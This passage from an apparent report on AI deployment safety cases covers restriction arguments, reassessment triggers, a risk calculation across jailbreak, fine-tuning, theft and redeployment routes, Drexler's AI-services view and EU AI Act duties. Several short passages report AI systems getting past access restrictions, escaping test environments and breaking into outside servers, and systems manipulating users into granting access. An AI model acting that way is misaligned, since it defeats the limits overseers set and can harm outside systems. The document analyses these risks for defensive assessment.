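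### When a system could obtain the missing tool

A developer may claim that its system can't cause some harm because it lacks the necessary tool or connection. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) warn that such claims become weaker as systems become more autonomous, since a highly autonomous system might obtain the missing tool or connection without anyone intending it to. Their paper is about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A system's design and training data can sometimes provide stronger evidence of inability. For GPT-2, they are enough to show without testing that it can't process audio.

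In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a missing tool limits a system's contextual capabilities but may not limit its reachable ones. The OpenAI model that spent an hour getting past a restriction had no outside access when it started. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models from both companies got from test environments into outside systems in 2026.

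A developer that argues a system is safe because it lacks a tool is making a restriction argument. The developer has to test whether the system can get the tool and whether a user might provide it. Stix and colleagues recommend planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. A safety case that requires people to approve new permissions should include evidence that they understand what they are approving.

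### Which changes should trigger a new assessment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Giving more people access to the same weights would not meet this test. Anthropic can still publish an analysis voluntarily, and its regular Risk Reports cover all its models, but a change such as the one on August 21 could take effect before the next report. Anthropic's June promise to give the US government early access to new models and their safeguards likewise applies to models that materially advance the frontier.

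The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more than a model's capabilities. Stix and colleagues note that it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. Google DeepMind has voluntarily committed to assessing abilities that could help a system undermine human control. Stix and colleagues argue that companies can reduce the risk now by limiting where a system operates, what tools it has and what it may do with them. If they are right, testing the weights once isn't enough to assess the risk, and a change to any of these limits is a reason to reassess it.

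The table gives a practical set of triggers based on the changes described above.

| Change | Earlier evidence that still counts | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New product | Tests of the weights with safeguards off | Tests of the new product's filters, instructions and fallback model |
| New class of customer | Tests that assumed equally skilled users | Tests with people like the new customers, and checks on their accounts |
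| Looser safeguards for vetted users | Tests of the safeguards that stay on | Vetting, account security and monitoring of those users |
| Use inside the developer | Tests of what the weights can do | Limits on what the model can reach, and monitoring of staff use |
| Longer runs | Tests of short tasks, but only for short tasks | Tests of the new length, with monitoring of whole runs |
| New tool or scaffolding | Results for tasks that the addition can't help with | Ability tests with the addition and the existing tools together |

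After each change, the developer should compare the system with the configuration it last fully assessed, not just with the previous version. Otherwise it could make ten small changes, judge each too minor to matter, and end up with a product that nobody has assessed. It should also release the system first to a few users it can monitor, as OpenAI did, because some failures appear only in use.

A reviewer can ask for a short record of each change. The example below uses what Anthropic announced about Claude Security in August.

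| Item in the record | Claude Security, August 21, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Mythos 5, unchanged |
| New users | Claude Enterprise customers whose administrators enable the product |
| Purpose | Finding and fixing flaws in the customer's own code |
| Tools and permissions | The model reads code that the customer selects, and a person must approve every patch |
| Output | A list of flaws with ratings and suggested fixes |
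| Safeguards | Customers can't prompt the model directly; Anthropic mentions measures against abuse but doesn't describe them |
| Earlier claim that no longer holds | Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5 |
| Tests repeated in the new configuration | None reported |
| Conditions for pausing or reversing the change | None reported |

Anthropic may have run tests that it did not publish. It also hosts the product, so it could withdraw the product quickly. A reviewer would still need to see the test results and know what findings would lead Anthropic to do so.

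## Combining the routes into one risk estimate

A reviewer who has checked a product's jailbreak tests, fine-tuning rules, weight security and redeployment record has four separate findings. She needs to combine them into one judgement to approve or reject the deployment, and a rough calculation can help.

### Access and harm

Let p be the chance that a particular route gives a harmful actor the unrestricted model within the deployment window. Jailbreaks, fine-tuning, theft and redeployment each have their own p. Let h be the chance that an actor with this access causes the harm. Restrictions lower p by making the unrestricted model harder to reach. Removal lowers h by making the model less useful to an actor who reaches it.

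If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one opens follows from the same reasoning as repeated attempts to get past a filter:

risk = h × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]

Suppose p is 5% for jailbreaks, 1% for fine-tuning, 2% for theft and 3% for redeployment, and h is 10%. These numbers are invented for illustration. The table shows the result and the effect of three changes.

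| Case | Chance that some route opens | h | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.6% | 10% | 1.06% |
| Better classifiers halve the jailbreak route to 2.5% | 8.2% | 10% | 0.82% |
| Removal works on every route | 10.6% | 1% | 0.11% |
| Removal works only against jailbreaks and redeployment | 10.6% | 1% or 10%, depending on the route | 0.38% |

The last row is the most realistic case for removal, since people who hold the weights or can fine-tune them may restore the missing ability. The risk in that row is the sum of p × h over the routes: 0.05% for jailbreaks, 0.10% for fine-tuning, 0.20% for theft and 0.03% for redeployment. Adding slightly overstates the total because two routes could open at once. The same method gives 1.10% for the starting point.

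Whether these figures are acceptable depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of a limit for a catastrophe and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. Classifiers alone could not bring this product under 0.1%, because the other three routes would leave a risk of about 0.59% even if no jailbreak ever succeeded.

The calculation also shows where further work would reduce the risk most. At the starting point, jailbreaks contribute nearly half the risk. In the last row, theft contributes more than half, so halving the chance of theft would lower the risk by 0.10 percentage points, compared with only 0.025 for halving the chance of a jailbreak. A developer that has removed an ability may therefore gain more from protecting its weights than from improving its filters.

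### Correlated routes and layers

The four routes are probably not independent. For example, a state that attacks the developer's servers to get a model may also try to hijack customers' accounts. But correlation between routes has a limited effect on the risk estimate. If the other routes opened only when the jailbreak route did, the chance that some route opens would be 5%. If no two routes ever opened together, it would be 11%. The risk therefore lies between 0.5% and 1.1%, and the estimate that assumes independence is near the top of that range.

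Correlated failures increase risk more within a route, where an attacker has to get past several layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates the optimistic case, in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, and so all fail together once in ten billion times. If they shared a single weakness, they would all fail together 10% of the time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that engineers in the nuclear industry require layers of protection to be independent so that one "common cause failure" can't defeat several at once.

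Suppose the developer got its 5% for jailbreaks by multiplying a 50% chance that an attacker gets past trained refusal by a 10% chance that the attacker gets past the classifier. If attackers who get past the refusal also get past the classifier half the time, the true figure is 25%, and the risk from all four routes rises from 1.06% to about 2.9%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this.

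### Different actors, longer periods

A single value of h doesn't reflect the large differences between people who use different routes. A customer with a jailbreak may be an amateur, whereas whoever steals the weights probably has money and expert staff. Suppose h is 2% for jailbreakers, 30% for thieves and 10% for the others. The total risk is still 1.10%, but thieves now account for more than half of it and jailbreakers for less than a tenth. A developer who uses an average h can therefore get the total right and still prioritize the wrong route.

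Some of those actors would have caused the harm even without the model. To estimate the risk the deployment adds, the reviewer has to subtract their chance of success without the model. A state with its own weapons laboratory might have a high h but gain little from the model.

The values of p apply to a stated period. If the same yearly chances held for three years, the chance that some route opens would grow from 10.6% to 28.5%. It is doubtful that they would stay constant, because a report by the Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards can degrade as attackers develop new methods. Better tools for using the model may also raise h.

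### Why low estimates are hard to check

Suppose a developer claims a 2% yearly chance that its model weights will be stolen, and knows of no theft in the past five years. At 95% confidence, that record only rules out a yearly chance above 45%. Ruling out a chance above 2% would take nearly 150 years without a theft. The estimate therefore has to come mainly from attack exercises and expert judgement.

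An estimate can also be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose a developer claims that removal has cut h from 10% to 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that its tests missed something and h is still 10%. The reviewer should then use

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.51%

which is about 50 times the developer's figure. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the tests were wrong, so a still lower claimed h would hardly help. Better evidence for the claim would.

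This problem grows with the number of claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds that confidence can fall towards zero when a safety case depends on many independent claims that must all be true. With 20 such claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all of them hold is only about 36%. A false claim need not lead to harm, so this doesn't imply a 64% chance of disaster, but it is a reason to distrust a very small risk estimate that rests on a long argument.

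Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators ask independent experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and read it alongside the developer's safety case. Those experts could also supply their own values of p and h for the calculation here. If both sets of values lead to the same decision, that decision is much safer than one that depends on the developer's values.

### The uplift model for misuse safeguards

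*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to turn safeguard tests into a risk figure. Its example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Novices are defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause such harm is defined as more than two weeks of work. The safety case has to show that the assistant adds less than some threshold of expected harm.

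The model treats safeguards as a cost in time. Instead of asking whether an attacker gets in, it asks how much longer his project takes, and how many people would still bother. Its estimate has three steps:

- Estimate the harm that novices would cause with no assistant. Experts judge how many attempts there would be in a year (a), the expected damage from a success (D), how the chance of success grows with time spent, p(t), and how much time novices are willing to spend, described by a distribution f(t).
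- Estimate the harm with the assistant deployed. The developer first uses capability tests to estimate p(t) for a version without safeguards. A red team then measures E(r), the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r harmful requests, and the developer shifts the curve accordingly.
- Subtract the harm without the assistant from the harm with it.

For each scenario the expected yearly harm is

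R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the safeguards change p(t) through the rule

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

where Q is the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day with an unrestricted assistant. (The paper prints the unrestricted curve in its formula for the case with no assistant, apparently by mistake.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice makes four requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 30 days and 120 requests. If getting 120 requests past the safeguards takes 50 days, he reaches the same 10% only on day 80. The safeguards work if few novices would persist that long.

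The red team can submit anything it likes, and the developer grades each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to an unrestricted model's. The developer doesn't ban accounts during the main test, because bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Instead, the developer adds time to a tester's score for each ban the tester would have received, based on a separate test of how hard it is to open a new account.

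Testing continues after release, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold. To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months later, because novices need months to complete an attempt. A month would be too slow for a harm that takes only days to carry out.

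This is an advantage over the simple calculation with p and h, which treats access as all or nothing and ignores the developer's response. But the uplift model covers much less. It assumes that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices along one pathway, and that nobody outside the developer is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. It therefore leaves out theft. In the invented example above, routes other than jailbreaks accounted for more than half the risk.

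A developer of a model like Mythos 5 could not easily reuse the assumption about novices, because Anthropic thinks that model could materially help expert teams. The developer would need a separate estimate for expert teams, with its own values for time, money and skill.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues also acknowledge that the uplift model is a toy with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions. A developer can choose values that err on the side of caution, but too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The case is also hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, or where there are so many ways to cause it that no set of test requests represents them all.

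They are too confident in the model's assumption that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Under this assumption, the assistant can make attempts more likely to succeed but can't lead more people to try. The model could badly understate the risk if a chatbot makes a weapon look achievable to people who would otherwise never have started.

### Newer quantitative estimates

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) avoid that assumption in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They separate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success, and let AI affect all four. They first estimate each factor without AI. Then they ask experts how each would change if attackers had a model able to solve a given benchmark task, and run simulations to combine the answers into a range. The result is a claim such as an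 X% chance of more than $Y in yearly damage.

Their sample question to experts is about a criminal group assumed to have "full access" to the model. The answers therefore help estimate h, but the developer of a restricted product would still have to estimate p. The uplift model is better for estimating p, at least for jailbreaks, so the two methods could complement each other.

Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than estimating the right probability. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists on real harm from AI against which to check such models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks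 and breaks down how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty.

For biology, the best available figures are forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities. This increase of 1.2 percentage points covers the whole world and all models, so it can't be used as the risk from one product.

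A later exercise gives two reasons to be careful with h. Forecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial that tested how much language models helped people with practical biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that generalists with strong forecasting records were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts. The uplift model, however, takes many of its inputs from experts on the threat. The forecasters also thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak, so a developer shouldn't multiply h by whatever uplift it measures in the laboratory.

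In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider a fictional robotics company deciding whether to have an AI agent write its product code. They conclude that such customers need a safety case for the underlying model and that developers don't currently supply one. The furniture retailer from the earlier example is in the same position. It can estimate the risk from its own filters and tools, but only the developer can say how likely the weights are to be stolen or how they respond to fine-tuning.

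They also ask decision-makers to list the simplifications in an argument and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. In the example, the assumption that the four routes are independent is true enough if the reviewer would make the same decision at 0.5% and at 1.1%, but the assumption that the layers inside the jailbreak route are independent may not be.

### Which claims survive which events

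Most product claims include no numbers, but they still imply something about p or h. "The model cannot do it" implies that h is close to zero for every realistic actor. "It will not do it through this product" implies only that p is low for people who use the product as offered. "Nobody can make it do so cheaply" implies that h is low for actors below a certain budget, so it means little until the developer states the budget.

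| Event | "Cannot" | "Will not through this product" | "Cannot be made to cheaply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Survives, unless the jailbreak brings out the ability and so refutes the claim | Fails for the requests that the jailbreak unlocks, until the developer fixes it | Survives, unless the user can paste in the missing knowledge |
| Fine-tuning | Survives if the developer's own tests included fine-tuning at least as thorough | Fails if the training weakens refusals and no filter covers the tuned model | Survives up to the stated budget |
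| Theft of the weights | Survives while the margin of safety covers what the thief can add | Stays true of the product but doesn't apply to the stolen copy | Survives up to the stated budget, which a state may easily exceed |
| Redeployment | Survives if the tests covered the new tools and users | Needs new evidence, because the claim was about the old product | Survives, unless the new product can look up the missing knowledge |

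## Assessing the claim that a deployed system is only a service

Companies often describe an AI product by its job, such as translating documents or answering customers' questions. This description can also serve as a safety claim, since a system that only translates seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. There is a serious defence of the idea that AI is safer as a set of services than as a general agent. It predates today's chatbots and is more cautious than most product claims.

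### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out this defence. It proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which general intelligence belongs to a large and growing collection of systems that each perform tasks. One of those tasks is developing new systems. Some of the new systems may be agents, but progress doesn't depend on them. Earlier writers on very advanced AI had typically imagined a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable.

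A summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong defines a service as an AI system whose results, resources and running time are bounded. These bounds limit what the system does but leave open how much it knows. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a future Google Translate that catches subtleties even native speakers miss. Such a system would need to know a great deal about engineering, history and science, but it would still only translate.

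In this model, researchers develop a service by choosing a problem, deciding what counts as a good solution, and running an optimisation process that produces a system to solve it. AI can speed up each of these stages, so the technology can improve quickly without any system modifying itself.

Drexler also distinguishes doing a task from learning to do it. A human translator learns by translating, so the two are hard to separate. A developer can instead collect experience from thousands of running copies, train a new version elsewhere, and test it before releasing it. This matters for safety because customers use the same version that the developer tested.

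Drexler had several other reasons for thinking services safer. A developer can give a service an objective that is limited in time and scope and penalises resource use and side effects, so that going beyond the task would not help a well-optimised system meet its objective. Systems with different training and no shared memory can check each other's work, and collusion between them is easy to disrupt. People can also supervise the development process without approving every step.

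These arguments mainly address the danger that an AI system will do harm in pursuit of its own broad goals. They are much weaker for the danger that a customer will use a service to do harm, and Drexler didn't claim otherwise. In one chapter of his report, he argues that the services model "brings ample risks", including that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. In another, he says that the model's safety advantages mitigate but do not solve the problem of controlling such agents. Citing Drexler for the view that services are safe therefore overstates his claim.

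### Whether services would stay narrow

Early critics doubted that narrow services could compete with more general systems. The economist Robin Hanson, who was sympathetic to Drexler, collected their objections in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Rohin Shah argued that deep learning usually works better when one system learns a whole task than when engineers divide it into parts, so a single general agent would eventually outperform a collection of services. Another critic argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something competitive.

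Hanson replied that people have long predicted a few giant firms would take over the economy, but coordination inside a large firm is costly, and most economists don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thought people who expected AI to become one large, unstructured system were making a similar mistake, since even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure.

Both sides were partly right. Products such as Fable 5 have a lot of structure, including classifiers, a fallback model and access tiers, but most of it lies outside the weights. A single set of weights can write software, translate and discuss chemistry. Hanson's comparison therefore fits the products better than the models inside them.

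### Two meanings of "service"

"Service" can mean a system built or trained for one task, such as a network trained only to estimate house prices from floor plans, which has no other use. It can also mean a general model that a company offers through a narrow product, such as the furniture retailer's support assistant. Both fit the definition above while running, since each does a bounded job with bounded resources.

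Someone who steals the weights of the house-price network can estimate house prices, but someone who steals the weights behind the support assistant can use everything that model can do, without the product's restrictions. A developer can therefore make an inability argument for the first kind of service, but only a restriction argument for the second.

Developers also adapt general models to particular jobs, which may or may not remove the models' other abilities. Fine-tuning a general model on legal contracts makes it better at contracts but probably leaves most of its other abilities in place. Distilling it into a small new network using only contracts may produce a model that is narrow. Companies have a commercial reason to do this because small models cost less to run. But a developer that says its product runs on a "specialised model" should explain how it specialised the model and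 report tests of the abilities the model is supposed to lack.

Drexler's favourite example of a service was machine translation. He pointed out that translation systems already learned from open-ended collections of text, and argued that broad knowledge is compatible with a safe focus on one task. So a service in his sense might be made to do more than the task it performs.

### What foundation models changed

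Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. Many readers thought he was describing a world where developers train a separate model for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate. Foundation models, meaning large general models that developers adapt to many uses, made that approach wasteful.

The reason is cost. Suppose that training a good model for one task from scratch costs T, that training a general model costs F, and that adapting the general model to one task costs a. For n tasks, the two approaches cost

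separate models: n × T

one adapted general model: F + n × a

If training a separate model for each task costs $100 million, training a general model costs $1 billion, and adapting the general model to each task costs $1 million, the general model becomes cheaper at the eleventh task. For 1,000 tasks it costs $2 billion, compared with $100 billion for separate models. These figures are invented, but the general model is cheaper whenever adaptation costs much less than training and there are enough tasks.

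As a result, most services now have abilities their task doesn't require. The retailer wants an assistant that can answer questions about deliveries, and the cheapest way to get one is to rent a model that can also answer questions about organic chemistry. Products from unrelated companies may share the same flaws because they are built from the same few models, so having one service check another is less useful. On the other hand, a few developers can apply safeguards for everyone who rents from them, which would be harder if thousands of companies trained their own models.

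Four years after publishing *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote in a review of the report that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had diverged from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but saw that a single general technology could translate, summarise and write code. He argued that developers can still direct a general model into a focused role through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts, and that its generality makes this easier.

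He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that general agents would be too complex to be attractive. They showed that one system could have broad abilities, and suggested that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He found the implications for safety "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many kinds of people could readily attempt the worst behaviour of an agent if somebody prompted it to. But he still held that a single powerful agent is riskier than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones.

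Drexler's reply answers the objection to his model of how people use AI, but it doesn't support a claim that the underlying model is harmless. It gives a reason to doubt that claim, because if one prompt can put a model into a focused role, another prompt can put it into a different role.

Drexler thought foundation models strengthened his separation of doing from learning, because they learn a great deal from text without acting in the world. But they also weaken it, because a deployed system can gain ability from its notes and documents while its weights stay the same. Shah raised a version of this concern in 2019, noting that a trained system with access to external memory might plan and learn after deployment.

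### Is GPT-4 a service by nature?

People who accepted that foundation models had changed the situation still disagreed in 2023 about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. One side described it as the kind of bounded service Drexler had in mind, because it answered questions and stopped, and its copies did not plot together or pursue long-term goals. The other side replied that OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a service for business reasons, which was little evidence about the nature of the model. People were already connecting it to software that let it act on its own.

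They also disagreed about whether many copies of one model count as many systems. The copies share the same training and knowledge, and people who saw GPT-4 as a single system thought this left little room for the rivalry and mutual checking that Drexler relied on. Their opponents pointed out that a copy's behaviour depends partly on its prompt, and that nobody had yet seen copies of GPT-4 coordinating.

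The first side had a point about GPT-4, which was unreliable at long tasks however people packaged it. Its limits therefore came partly from a lack of ability, and not only from OpenAI's choice of product. But later models are much less limited in this way, and developers now sell the same weights both as chat assistants and as agents that work for hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and describing them as a service would not have prevented it.

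A service description that was accurate for GPT-4 could therefore be misleading if reused for its successors. When a developer does this, a reviewer should ask how much of the old product's safety came from the old model's limited capabilities.

### From "it is a service" to "it is safe"

Suppose a company says that its product is a translation service and is therefore safe. The argument needs four steps:

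1. The company offers the system for translating.
2. The system does nothing except translate.
3. Translating can't cause the harm in question.
4. The model behind the system can't cause that harm.

A contract or product page is enough to establish step 1, but step 2 depends on how the company enforces the limit. A customer may be able to get the model to write software instead, so the company needs the same evidence about jailbreaks as it would for any other restriction.

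Step 2 also covers the system's means. A system with a bounded task may still take extra resources, because they can make success more certain. Suppose that a system's objective gives 100 points for success, and that the system has a 95% chance of succeeding with its current resources and a 99% chance with more. Taking more is worth four points on average. Drexler's proposal to penalise resource use would work here if the penalty were more than four points, but a developer can only penalise the side effects it thinks of, and training may not produce a system that follows the objective exactly.

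The OpenAI model that worked alone for long periods had a bounded task, but it still spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access. The task description did not limit what the model did to complete the task. Time limits, spending limits and narrow permissions are better evidence than a task description, because software outside the model can enforce them whatever the model is trying to do.

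Step 3 is plausible for many harms but false for some. A translation service that works perfectly could translate a weapons manual for someone who can't read the original. To show that a task is harmless, the company has to consider the worst use a customer could make of a correct answer. It may need to restrict subjects as well as tasks.

If the first three steps hold, the company has a good restriction argument for this product for as long as its current permissions stay in place. Step 4 does not follow, because it also covers configurations that the company doesn't maintain. For example, another firm may already be selling a coding agent that runs on the same weights.

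Step 4 can be true when the developer trained the model only to translate. The evidence would then come from the training data and from tests that included fine-tuning, and calling the system a "service" would add no further evidence.

### What the defence gets right

A model does harm only when somebody runs it, however alarming its absolute capabilities. A retailer that rents a model for customer support is not responsible for every use that others make of that model. For the retailer's own decision, it is more useful to know whether the assistant can leak customers' addresses than whether the underlying model could write an exploit under other conditions.

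Permissions also constrain a running system in a way that trained refusal does not. If the software that issues refunds rejects any request above $50, a customer who gets the model to request $5,000 will still not receive it. Permissions can fail through a software flaw or a stolen password, but security engineers know how to look for these problems.

The comparison with people is the best argument for relying on restrictions. No institution certifies people by removing their abilities. A pharmacist knows which drugs would kill a patient, and the public relies on licensing, record-keeping, supervision and the threat of prosecution. Society would lose most of the benefit of pharmacists if it insisted that they know nothing dangerous. It would similarly lose much of the benefit of AI if every product's safety had to depend on the model lacking dangerous abilities, and developers probably couldn't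 meet that requirement for the most capable models.

The comparison with a pharmacist fails because a model can be copied. Someone could steal its weights overnight, run ten thousand copies, and remove its refusals with a few dollars' worth of training. A pharmacist who misuses her knowledge also risks her career and freedom, whereas the people who deploy a stolen model may be beyond the reach of any regulator. The arrangements that work for professionals would best suit a hosted model whose weights are secure, because the developer could then supervise every copy.

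The defence shows that a developer can offer some products without first removing every dangerous ability, but not that a product's narrowness can replace evidence about who controls the weights.

### Intended purpose and model capability in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems and general-purpose models separately. For most systems, the provider's duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company's description of its service therefore affects its legal duties.

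A support assistant that answers questions about furniture deliveries is not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, though customers must generally be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. A system intended for filtering job applications normally is high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, its provider will have to manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Risk management has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, so the provider must also consider what else customers might do with the system.

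The Act also exempts some narrow systems from the high-risk category. A system in a sensitive area such as recruitment may be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task like sorting documents into categories. The provider has to document this assessment, and the exemption isn't available if the system profiles people.

The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. It defines these models by their generality and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider puts them on the market. Offering such a model only through a translation product wouldn't change its classification. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Capability is the main test, but the European Commission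 can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many businesses use it.

| | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What the duties mainly depend on | The intended purpose | General capability, with added duties for systemic risk |
| Effect of a narrower product description | Can take the system out of the high-risk category | None on whether the model counts as general-purpose |
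| Main duties at the strictest level | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing; mitigation of systemic risks; incident reporting; security of the model |
| If a customer changes the purpose | The customer may take over the provider's duties | The developer's duties remain |

The last row could apply to the furniture retailer if it started using its support assistant to filter job applications. The retailer could then become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the weights and the developer stayed the same. The developer would still have to evaluate and secure the model.

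This division matches the difference between a claim about a deployment and a claim about weights. Neither set of duties requires the developer to remove dangerous abilities, so the Act allows developers to manage risk through restriction. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model itself against attackers, and describing the product's purpose doesn't provide that protection.

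The Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. But its minimum list for this documentation includes items such as intended tasks, architecture, formats and training data, and not test results on dangerous abilities or evidence about the security of the weights. The retailer could therefore comply with the law and still lack the information it needs to judge the model underneath its service.

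### When a service description supports a safety claim

A service description can support a safety claim if the company meets these conditions:

- It states the task, the users, the longest run and the permissions, and software outside the model enforces them. An instruction to the model is not enough for a serious harm.
- It has tested whether customers can get the system to do other things, and has considered what the worst customer could do with the output when the system works as intended.
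- It has tested the system with its memory, documents and search tools switched on, and any training on customers' data produces a new version that the company tests before release.
- It limits the claim to this deployment, and repeats the relevant tests when it puts the weights to a new use.
- Whoever controls the weights has given evidence that outsiders can't run them without the restrictions, or that little harm would follow if they did.

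The last condition depends on the developer, but it may hardly matter for the furniture assistant, because the retailer's product gives a thief no easier route to the weights than the products of the developer's other customers do. The retailer could reasonably say that its assistant handles orders and deliveries, can't issue refunds above $50 and can't access other shoppers' records. It could support each part of that claim with a permission list and test results, without claiming anything about chemistry.

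The developer can't use that statement as evidence that its model is safe. The retailer's assistant is one narrow product, and other customers run the same weights with different tools and permissions. The developer would have to make its own argument about the model.
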